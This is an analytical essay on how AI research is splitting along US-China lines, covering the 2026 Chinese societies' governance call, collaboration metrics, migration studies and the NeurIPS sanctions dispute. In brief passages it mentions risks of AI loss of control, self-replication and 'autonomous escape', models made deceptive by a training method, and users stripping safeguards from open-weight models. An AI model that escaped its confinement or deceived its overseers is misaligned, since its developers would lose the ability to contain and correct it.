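# Geopolitical fragmentation of AI research and the feasibility of inclusive global AI governance

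## The 2026 call for fair AI governance and the background to it

On 13 April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific societies published a joint call for an "open, fair, inclusive, and effective" system of global AI governance. Global AI governance means the rules, institutions and agreements through which states, companies and scientific bodies try to steer AI across borders, and no single organisation is in charge of it. The societies, whose fields range from automation and electronics to cryptography and the editing of scientific journals, belong to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for the country's learned societies. The state news agency Xinhua's report, *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), links the call to a recent dispute with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In late March, CAST and several societies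 had announced a boycott of NeurIPS after it cited a US sanctions list in barring certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers.

English-language coverage quoted only a few lines of the call. The full text, in Chinese and in an official English version, is in 中国青少年科技教育工作者协会's *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议* (2026), a reprint by an association of science educators that belongs to CAST. The English title, "Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance", suggests a worldwide society that does not exist. In the Chinese title, "global" describes "AI governance", so a plainer translation would be "Initiative of scientific and technological societies on global AI governance". The official English also changes the strength of a demand by translating "reasonable" sharing of technological results as "equitable" sharing; Jiang (2026), in *New initiative advocates for global AI governance*,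 kept "reasonable". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so "security" in the official English has a wider meaning than an English reader would expect.

The societies make human well-being the guiding principle of AI research and ask researchers to collect examples of public benefit that others can copy. They treat security as the baseline, which means that AI must stay under human control and ethical review should accompany research from start to finish. The dangers they list range from everyday problems such as disinformation and privacy leaks to "AI loss of control, self-replication, and autonomous escape". Autonomous escape means that a system gets out of the environment in which its developers confine it. Readers who know the call only for its attack on monopolies would miss these safety concerns, which could have come from a Western AI safety group.

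On fairness, the signatories affirm the right of all countries to take part equally in AI research and governance, and also each country's right to its own policies, fitted to national conditions. They oppose "technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive 'small circles', and unreasonable technological monopolies". "Small circles" is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy for closed groupings of allied states. As remedies the societies propose joint research, joint training and shared platforms with developing countries, mutual recognition of standards, and an international institution to govern AI within the United Nations framework. (China had already proposed a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025.)

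They want the public to understand how far the technology has come and what its risks are. Here communication is mostly one-way. Scientists explain, "guide" and respond to concerns, and citizens have no part in the decisions.

The societies do not accuse any country or company by name. They do not mention chips, sanctions or export controls, and they do not say what would make a monopoly reasonable. None of their proposals includes funding or dates.

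### What CAST is

News reports variously describe CAST as non-governmental and government-affiliated, and its own documents partly support both descriptions. On its *About Us* page, CAST calls itself China's largest "non-governmental organization" of scientific and technological professionals, with 210 national member societies. In the same sentence, it calls itself a bridge between those professionals and the Communist Party and government. It is also a constituent member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's top political advisory body.

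CAST is blunter in the documents it writes for a domestic audience. In its 2022 budget, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CAST (2022) describes itself as "a people's organization under the leadership of the CCP", and the first duty it lists is to guide scientists in studying Xi Jinping Thought and to publicise the Party's line. The translators add that the Chinese government funds CAST. Its counterpart in the capital, 北京市科学技术协会 (2026), describes itself in the same way in this year's budget, with the city's Party committee as the leader.

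Status as a "people's organisation" has legal consequences. An ordinary Chinese association needs the consent of a supervising authority and must then register with the state. Article 3 of the *Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations (Revised in 2016)* (2016) exempts people's organisations that are members of the CPPCC. CAST is such a member, so it is presumably exempt, which would make it neither a ministry nor an ordinary association. Its leadership overlaps with the political system. Wang Guangqian, a vice-chairman of the CPPCC's National Committee, became CAST's chairman in July 2026 and said that its new committee must "uphold the Party's overall leadership" (CPPCC National Committee, *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee*, 2026). He Junke, the first secretary of CAST's secretariat, is also secretary of its leading Party members group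 (CPPCC National Committee, *Wang Guangqian attends main forum of 28th CAST annual meeting in Beijing*, 2026).

The sixteen societies have a different standing. The China Instrument and Control Society, one of the sixteen, describes its own position in its annual budget, *中国仪器仪表学会部门预算2026年公开稿* (2026). Scientists and engineers formed it voluntarily, it is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and CAST supervises it. It has more than 50,000 individual members and expects an income of about 53 million yuan, with 3.9 per cent coming from the state budget and 94 per cent from its own fees and services. The state therefore has little financial leverage over this society, though the other fifteen may differ.

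CAST's *中国科学技术协会团体会员管理办法* (2023) requires member organisations to accept CAST's leadership and carry out its decisions. A national society must have a functioning Party organisation before it can join. Once it is a member, it must publicise the Party's policies and report its candidates for senior posts to CAST at least fifteen working days before a change. Members keep their separate legal personality and may criticise CAST's work, but they need approval to leave.

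It therefore matters who organised the April call. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* names a science-policy association as coordinator, but the Chinese preface to the text, which is the better authority, names CAST. The only full list of signatories found so far is in NetEase's *《全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议》正式发布*, a repost by a business federation in Hangzhou. It includes thirteen Chinese national societies, no foreign national societies, and three bodies with international names, for digital mapping of the Earth, robotics and intelligent manufacturing.

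The US National Academies also have a government charter, an 1863 act of Congress, though the National Academy of Sciences (2026) describes them as private, nonprofit and independent. CAST differs in its duty to follow a ruling party, and the effect is visible in the wording of the April call. The societies cite the government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*), which China (2025) submitted again to a UN panel last November. The two documents share several phrases, though the societies' preamble adds "inclusive" to the government's request for "open, fair and effective" mechanisms. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping, in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, likewise asked for a global effort and objected to the "overstretching" of national security.

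The call is therefore good evidence of what China's leadership and scientific establishment will endorse together, but not of what individual Chinese researchers believe. The fact that a Party-led body wrote it does not settle whether its claims, including those about monopoly, are correct.

### What other scientific bodies have asked for

The nearest comparison is with the academies of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. According to the Indian National Science Academy's *BRICS Science Academies Forum Meeting 2026* (2026), their forum first met online on 8 June 2026, and thirteen academies, eight from member countries and five from partner countries, endorsed a joint statement. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research institution separate from CAST, signed for China.

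The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) shares the April call's diagnosis, writing that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms" and that regulation should respect each country's circumstances. But the academies accuse nobody, do not use the words "hegemony" or "monopoly", propose no UN institution and do not mention loss of control. The faults they find in AI systems are opacity, bias and a poor fit with local populations. Most of their statement concerns uses of AI in materials, health care, climate, farming and disaster warning. They are also more specific than the April call about what to build, suggesting exchanges of researchers, multilingual models trained on material from the developing world, and perhaps a BRICS AI Research and Innovation Network with shared standards and tests. Such a network would itself be a club, but whether it would count as a "small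 circle" depends on how exclusive it became, and the Chinese societies give no criterion for that.

The G7 science academies have used some of the same vocabulary. In 2024 they wanted "globally coordinated and inclusive governance" of AI, according to Feedstuffs' *G7 Science Academies call for action on AI, antibiotics, ag production*. Librarianship.ca's *G7 Science Academies Issue Joint Statement* (2025) reports that their 2025 declaration stressed academic freedom, institutional autonomy and research security, which is the protection of research from theft, misuse and foreign interference. The two sides are most likely to clash over research security, because Beijing may see an academic barrier in a check on foreign partners that a G7 academy considers prudent. Institutional autonomy is also hard to reconcile with CAST's membership rules. The G7 academies' 2026 statements covered the Arctic,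 satellites and brain health, according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026), so there is no comparable G7 statement from this year to set beside the Chinese one.

Two other appeals from the same weeks brought people together across the political divide. On 27 March a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of state and government asked for a more inclusive global dialogue and called the UN's role indispensable. Their text, The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), rejects the idea that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. It also condemns AI-assisted mass surveillance and the premature use of commercial AI in weapons, which the sixteen societies do not mention. From 17 to 19 April, Chinese and Western scientists met at the Royal Society in London for the fifth of the International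 Dialogues on AI Safety. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that they signed a consensus statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and the spread of biological misuse, and warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. Four days after the Chinese call, scientists from rival countries could still agree on a danger common to all of them, though fairness was not on their agenda.

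### Models, chips and restrictions

Understanding the complaint about monopoly requires some idea of what it takes to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Developers then train the model on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, which turns it into a useful assistant.

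A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of the first phase at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four for the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024 and by now an old one, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A single specialised chip of that generation, doing some 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 3,000 years. Sixteen thousand of them, wired together in one data centre, need about ten weeks. This computing power is what people in the field call compute, and running a finished model for millions of users takes a great deal more of it.

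Besides chips, a developer needs data, engineers who know how to keep a training run from failing, and enough money for the experiments that come before it. Governments can restrict some of these inputs much more easily than others. Chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, and customs officers can stop them at the border. Engineers can emigrate if another country grants them a visa. Text on the public internet is hard to keep from anyone.

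After training a model, the developer decides who gets the weights. Many companies keep them private and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off a customer or a whole country. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and run or modify the model. The developer cannot take the copies back, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards with further training. Open weights do not make a model fully open, since the training data and code often stay private, and a university without chips may be unable to run a large model even if it has the weights.

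Governments restrict all this with two legal instruments that news reports often confuse, export controls and sanctions. An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending a particular technology, such as a chip, software or technical know-how, to certain foreign places or persons. Sanctions instead target particular persons. US persons, for example, may generally not deal with anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN list), whatever the goods or services.

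The confusion arises partly because the US Commerce Department also keeps a list of names, the Entity List, which is used for export control. If a Chinese laboratory is on the Entity List, an American firm needs a licence to send it controlled chips, but an American journal can usually publish its papers because published research mostly falls outside the export rules. If the laboratory is on the SDN list, the journal must determine whether reviewing and editing a paper is a forbidden service or comes under an exemption. China also has both export controls and sanctions, under its Export Control Law of 2020 and its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021.

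### Four claims to test

The call and the boycott that preceded it rest on four independent claims. The claim that research should be free of politics comes from the boycott. Xinhua reported that CAST and the societies that joined it said politicising academic exchange undermines openness and equality. The April text does not say this, and the nearest it comes is its opposition to "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles". States pay for research, issue visas and treat some results as military assets, so research cannot be completely free of politics anywhere, and an association with a duty to publicise a party line is poorly placed to argue that it should be. AIR Net's *研究者在人工智能发展与治理中的角色与职责* (2025), a statement from an international research network with Chinese and British leaders, places the obligation on researchers and asks them to be neutral. It is more useful to test the narrower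 question of whether conferences, journals and laboratories can keep rivalry between states from determining who takes part and what they conclude, and what science loses when they fail.

The claim that technological monopoly is wrong combines a factual claim, that a monopoly exists, with a judgment about it. Technological monopoly can be defined as control of a necessary input or product by so few suppliers that others have no practical substitute. Evidence on chips, cloud services and models can show where that condition holds. Judging whether a given monopoly is "unreasonable" requires a standard, and the societies offer none. A firm that leads because its engineering is better has done something different from a government that withholds a product, even if the customer who goes without sees no difference. A serious counterargument is that a dangerous technology is easier to supervise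 when few organizations control it, but outsiders may then be unable to supervise those organizations.

Equal participation could mean an equal right to attend or an equal chance to influence the result. An equal right to attend is easy to grant and to verify by counting seats. Verifying equal influence would require evidence of whose proposals survive into final texts, and of which delegations have the experts and compute to check what others tell them. The societies' insistence on national paths complicates matters, because a country that may always go its own way has less need of a voice in common rules, and its neighbours have less protection from what it does.

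The societies assume that such governance is possible when they ask for a UN institution, but they never argue for it. No world authority can compel the United States or China, so an agreement would hold only if each preferred keeping it to breaking it and could check the other's compliance without relying on trust. Each additional member would add legitimacy but might also add another veto. Such governance could prove impossible even if the other claims are all sound. Conversely, the great powers could reach a working agreement on a few shared dangers, like those the scientists discussed in London, while the monopolies and unequal influence remain.

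## What it means for AI research to fragment

When the sixteen societies object to "academic barriers", they imply that politics is dividing a research community that used to work together. Such a community fragments when it splits into groups that collaborate, publish, cite and share less across a political line than would be expected from their size. The comparison with size matters because a falling share of joint papers may reflect only a change in the groups' relative sizes. A low number of joint papers may also reflect only the preference of scientists everywhere for partners who live nearby and speak their language.

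Research can be competitive without being fragmented. Two laboratories can race for the same result while they read each other's papers and hire each other's students. A country also doesn't fragment a field by publishing more. If Chinese universities double the number of papers they write among themselves and write as many as before with foreign co-authors, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors falls even though nobody has ended a partnership.

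AI research can fragment without producing a wider variety of approaches. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* attributes the field's loss of variety to economies of scale and to the large companies that have driven deep learning, neither of which depends on a political border. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, find that the two countries' AI patents are converging in scale and technical direction. If the two research communities separated now, they would mostly duplicate each other's work.

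Fragmentation can appear in joint papers, citations, the movement of researchers, shared conferences and journals, and shared code and models. Most studies rely on joint papers because they are the easiest to count. These counts miss other links, such as an American company building a product on a Chinese model, and code and models leave few traces in publication databases.

### Salton's index

The simplest way to allow for size is Salton's index, named after the computer scientist Gerard Salton:

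S = J ÷ √(A × B)

Here A and B are the numbers of papers from two countries and J is the number they wrote together. Suppose that in year one A is 400, B is 200 and J is 60. The index is 60 ÷ √80,000, or 0.21. In year two A is 500, B is 1,000 and J is 90, so the index is 90 ÷ √500,000, or 0.13. Joint papers rose by half while the intensity of collaboration fell by about 40 per cent. To keep the index at 0.21, the two countries would have needed 150 joint papers in year two.

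The same figures show a different trend for each country. The share of country A's papers written with B rose from 15 to 18 per cent, while the share of country B's papers written with A fell from 30 to 9 per cent. AI research shows a similar pattern. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers about 600,000 papers from leading AI conferences and journals, reports that the United States has become more likely to work with China, while China's rate of working with the United States has declined slightly since 2017.

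The index does not show why the 60 papers are missing. Officials may have blocked them, or B's growth may have come from new universities whose staff have no foreign contacts yet. The index also reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two countries are equal in size and write every paper together, so unequal pairs score slightly lower.

As a real example, *Whose fairness?* (2026) gives national and joint totals for research on bias in AI, which make the index easy to calculate.

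| Pair | Papers | Joint papers | Salton's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK | 389 and 79 | 29 | 0.17 |
| UK and Germany | 79 and 60 | 9 | 0.13 |
| US and Germany | 389 and 60 | 14 | 0.09 |
| US and China | 389 and 60 | 13 | 0.09 |
| UK and China | 79 and 60 | 5 | 0.07 |

In this small field, American researchers work about as intensively with China as with Germany, a US ally. The counts are low and don't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that every part of AI research has split.

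### What the publication records show

In the most often quoted study of the split, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe a network led by the West until 2009, China's rise as a second centre, a peak in collaboration between 2017 and 2021, and a "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. Lead author Marina Zhang told The Wire China in April 2026 that the US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of papers written jointly has since declined. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the change to politics, but they cannot test that explanation with co-authorship data.

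The same peak year appears in a broader set of technologies. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, covers more than seven million papers on 74 technologies. Its measure is close to Salton's index, but it gives more weight to a paper by one American and one Chinese author than to a paper that also has three German authors. US scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but only slightly more than a quarter by 2024. The intensity of US-Chinese collaboration has fallen back towards its 2005 level.

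Total counts of joint papers suggest milder fragmentation. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, found that the number of joint US-China AI papers was still growing, by about 3 per cent, and that each country was the other's top AI collaborator by far. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) likewise presents China as the West's leading partner in the field. These findings are compatible with falling intensity, as the worked example shows.

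Small changes in the totals are not very reliable, however. One edition of Stanford University's AI Index counted about 9,660 joint US-China papers in 2021, down from more than 10,000 the year before, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the next year's edition reported growth of 2.1 per cent over the same period. The 2026 paper also links a fall in machine learning's international share between 2020 and 2024 to weaker US-China ties, again without testing the cause.

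A more demanding method compares actual collaboration with what would be expected by chance. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to count how many each pair of countries wrote together each year. They then generated random networks in which each country kept, on average, its total number of collaborations and its number of partners. To measure how unusual each tie was, they subtracted the expected number of joint papers from the actual number and divided by the standard deviation. The US and China collaborated with and cited each other less than expected, and the gap widened from 2000 to 2021 even as the raw numbers rose.

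This divergence began well before the US and Chinese governments came into conflict over technology. Gallo and colleagues also found that the most productive European countries have drifted apart, though countries such as France and Germany have no comparable political conflict. Large research systems may simply become more self-sufficient as they grow. Politics may have widened the divide between the US and China, but it cannot explain all of it.

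The rest of the world has not split neatly into two camps either. The UK and Germany moved closer to the US and away from China, while South Korea, Singapore, India, Poland and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, Canada, Japan, Israel and the Netherlands moved closer to both, so ideas can pass indirectly between the US and China through several countries.

China's growth complicates all these measures. Authors in China now account for 40 per cent of the roughly 40,000 articles that the New York-based Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, publishes each year. The Wire China reports that this is double the figure for 2020. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, argues that such growth explains most of the fall in the international share of China's papers. China's total output across all sciences rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31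 million in 2025, and its purely domestic papers rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. Its international papers therefore also increased, from about 140,000 to 230,000.

Wagner also found that the international share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and physics, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security policy were driving the change, the largest falls should have been in sensitive subjects like the first three. This is the best evidence against a simple story of decoupling, but it has a large gap. Wagner measured China's collaboration with all foreign countries together, so Chinese computer scientists could have replaced American collaborators with Saudis or Italians without changing the figure.

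Citation patterns also look different depending on whether China is compared with the whole world or only with the United States. Japan's science policy institute has reported that 62 per cent of citations to China's most-cited papers come from China, against 24 per cent for the American equivalent. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, tested whether this reflects insularity or size by randomly shuffling the links in a network of about 45 million papers. They found that Chinese authors cite their compatriots more than chance would predict, but that the excess has shrunk for about fifteen years. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, modelled 39 million papers in all fields, adjusting for distance and each city's output. They found that Chinese papers cite American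 work heavily, while American papers show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. They also found that the preference for US-China collaboration has declined since 2015.

### The movement of researchers

Migration may matter more than either measure, because people carry knowledge that papers leave out. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. Chinese researchers with American doctorates have historically stayed at a rate of around 90 per cent, so these figures show little effect from the years of tension. However, the ten who went to China were not average, and one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, the developer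 of the Kimi models.

Fewer AI researchers are moving to the US. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of NeurIPS authors at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent in the surveys that Sheehan and Zhuang use, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. That means that for every 100 who arrived in 2017, about 55 arrived in the year before the latest count and 11 in the latest. These figures cover newcomers from every country, so they are evidence that the US is attracting fewer people, but not that Chinese researchers in particular are staying away.

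In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used 129,223 online CVs to estimate that ethnically Chinese students in science and engineering became 15 per cent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes after 2016. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead.

### The causes, and how well the evidence supports them

Most of the better causal studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change over the same years in a similar group that it did not affect. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the policy.

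The strongest evidence of this kind concerns the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to early 2022. Only a small share of its 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and many concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese posts or income while receiving federal grants. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans with those who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, the researchers with American partners lost 6 per cent of their yearly citations and about 9 per cent of their papers in top journals, relative to their earlier levels. A new Chinese funding rule should have affected both groups, so the cause very probably lay on the American side. But Aghion and colleagues cannot separate the Initiative's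 effect from that of other US measures that year, including investigations by the National Institutes of Health, and they use "China Initiative" to refer to all of these measures.

Scientists in the United States were harmed as well. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 US scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who had worked only with other foreigners. After 2019 the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal money a year. Many changed topic, which reduced the loss for some, but not for those in the most sensitive fields. Jia and Roberts found a similar loss of productivity among life scientists with Chinese collaborators during the health institutes' investigations. The comparison is weaker here than on the Chinese side because China kept its borders closed until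 2023, so the pandemic disrupted work with China for longer than work with most other countries.

Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 poll of 1,949 researchers at leading US universities. Among those whose recent work involved China, 16 per cent had ended or suspended a collaboration early, most often because the Initiative made them want to keep their distance. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) found that a majority of Chinese-origin scientists in the US feared investigation, and that some were considering leaving the country or avoiding federal grants. These findings concern science in general, and nobody has produced an equally careful estimate for AI alone.

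The fear seems to have persisted after the Initiative ended. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Some members of Congress want to revive the Initiative.

It is unclear how much visa restrictions contributed to the drop in Chinese enrolment at US universities. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields, and renewals ran into long delays. But Flynn and colleagues date the drop from 2016, before those rules, and cite earlier research that found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students that could explain it. The decline was also steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states, a difference that applicants' sense of being unwelcome can explain but national visa policy cannot. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived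 hostility reduced enrolment more than formal rules did. Their enrolment data end in 2019, so they don't cover the collapse in arrivals that Stanford HAI reports for the last year, in which stricter visa policy may well have played a larger part.

Governments have also restricted joint research directly. The Biden administration narrowed the US-China science agreement. British public funding for joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, and the Australian Research Council's funding for projects with collaborators in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Despite the British cut, the intensity of UK-China collaboration levelled off rather than collapsing, by The Strategist's measure, so researchers evidently found other money or needed little. American curbs on investment in Chinese AI start-ups have coincided with the decline in joint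 papers, but no study links the two.

Evidence on the Chinese side is thinner and mostly circumstantial. China restricted inbound travel in March 2020, and daily flights to the US were still below 30 per cent of their earlier level in late 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the US. Such advice would keep some people at home, but no one has counted the visits or papers it prevented. The Quincy Institute notes that China's last two five-year plans dropped the separate section on international scientific cooperation, but cautions against reading this as a loss of interest.

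Career incentives are easier to connect to behaviour. Beijing has long paid scientists to return from abroad, and in March 2020 it stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. Scientists in China were already citing American research less by then, so the change cannot have started that trend, though it may have prolonged it. In the NeurIPS dispute this spring, CAST said it would not count papers from the 2026 conference when it assesses researchers. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. This account describes their motives, which publication counts cannot show, but it comes from one person.

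### Costs and security

Joint papers tend to be better. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* argues this for AI, and Wagner finds that China's international papers were cited at well over one and a half times the world average between 2018 and 2022, when its domestic papers were still below that average. Part of this must be selection, since strong researchers attract foreign partners. Aghion and colleagues come closer to measuring what is lost when research fragments. The loss they measure is about four times what it would be if each American co-author had contributed only a proportional share of a paper, and roughly what one would expect if the papers could not have existed without those co-authors.

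A defender of open science would see that estimate as a measure of waste, but an official who wants to slow a rival could see it as success, since Chinese researchers evidently got something from their American partners that they could not replace at home. Aghion and colleagues put the national loss at about 20 per cent of China's top-journal papers, or 60,000 in 2021 where there might have been 72,000. China's upward trend still continued, and affected American life scientists lost about as much per head.

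The security concern is real. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that many US measures responded to forced technology transfer and corporate espionage, and in 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute documented joint work between Australian universities and the Chinese military, some of it funded by Australian government grants. Publication data suggest that the restrictions were poorly targeted, though they cannot show how much theft the restrictions prevented. Li and colleagues found losses across the sciences, and most of the students who stayed away posed no threat. Brookings proposes a narrower rule that would prohibit joint work leading to military applications and permit talks on safety and ethics. This rule fits the evidence better, although in AI the same technique often serves both purposes.

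Separation would be hardest to defend in safety research. If a laboratory in Beijing discovers that a common training method makes models deceptive, developers in California need to know quickly, and vice versa. It is unknown how much fragmentation slows the spread of such findings. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that joint research on AI governance intensified while official cooperation broke down, partly because the risks are shared and the people involved already knew each other. The scientists' meeting in London in April was part of that network. The network is small, though, and the low rate at which American authors cite Chinese work suggests that they might not read a warning from outside it.

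### What still crosses the line

Much AI research crosses borders without collaboration. Researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, and anyone with an internet connection can read them the same day. The policy specialist Michael Sellitto told Tech Monitor that most academic AI research would reach Chinese researchers even without joint projects. Other research supports this view. In Wu and colleagues' model, distance strongly reduces collaboration between countries but barely affects citation. Flynn and colleagues found little or no loss of output among researchers in China who had relied on reading American science, whereas Aghion and colleagues found losses among those who had relied on American co-authors.

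Open-weight models spread ideas in a more usable form, and recently they have spread them from China to the West. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many US start-ups build on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen because these models perform well and cost little. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Qwen have changed industry practice. However, people can't learn how to rescue a failing training run by downloading a model, and that knowledge still moves mainly with people.

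Free access to papers also does not guarantee that scientists will read or cite them. After 2016, scientists in China cited American papers less, especially the newest ones, even though the papers were as easy to obtain as before. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States have also cited work from China less, although they are among the readers best placed to follow research published in Chinese.

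## Can AI research be kept apart from geopolitics?

CAST complained that NeurIPS had let a government decide who could submit papers. Politics can also influence what researchers conclude and how others use their results, and an institution may keep politics out of one of these three areas but not the others. A weapons laboratory hires only people with a security clearance and gives everything it makes to the state, but officials cannot dictate its measurements, because a weapon designed with false measurements would fail. The UN's climate panel takes authors from all over the world, but governments negotiate the wording of its summaries.

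Researchers who publish openly have the least control over how their work is used. A paper on recognising faces is as useful to a police force as to a maker of photo albums, and many people would rather leave that choice to elected governments than to researchers. Protecting participation and findings from geopolitics is more realistic than controlling use. The NeurIPS dispute tests whether participation can be protected, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI tests whether findings can be.

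### Four days in March

Exclusion from NeurIPS would have hurt Chinese researchers more than exclusion from almost any other conference. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to figures The Wire China cites.

On 23 March 2026 the San Diego-based foundation that runs NeurIPS published the handbook for that year's main track. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the handbook explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time in the conference's history. The foundation said it may not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people who represent sanctioned bodies. The handbook linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions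 for the US Treasury. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that this tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. A Huawei engineer who found the company listed there could reasonably have concluded that NeurIPS would reject any Huawei paper without reading it.

The China Computer Federation, the main society of Chinese computer scientists, opposed the rule on 25 March and asked researchers in China to stop submitting to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, turned down senior roles at the conference. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that a day later CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" and called on scholars everywhere to resist.

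Some of the protest came from outside China. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused, despite having no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. These refusals are evidence that Beijing had not organised all the outrage, though CAST's duties to the Party might have led an outsider to suspect that it had.

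On 27 March CAST withdrew its support and NeurIPS apologised. CAST probably acted first, since Yicai Global (2026) reported its decision at 11:06 Shanghai time, when it was still the evening of 26 March in California. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and wrote that it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the link and narrowed the text. By this account, no US official had asked for the wider ban, and NeurIPS had imposed it by trying too hard to comply.

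Most reports overstate the scope of CAST's withdrawal. CAST's *Statement* (2026) ended grants for attending NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". Applicants for CAST projects may no longer list a NeurIPS 2026 paper among their representative achievements, but CAST will still recognise the paper's influence if the relevant Chinese national society has evaluated it. The statement doesn't bind universities or other funders, though many researchers evidently expected them to follow it.

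### Which Chinese institutions the rule bars

Reports disagree about whom the rule affects, mostly because they confuse four American lists. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) says "various" US agencies have sanctioned Huawei, the drone maker DJI, China Telecom, the chipmaker SMIC, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, which is correct but vague. An automatically generated summary on Caixin Global's page puts Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision on the SDN list. Yicai Global refers to the "entity list".

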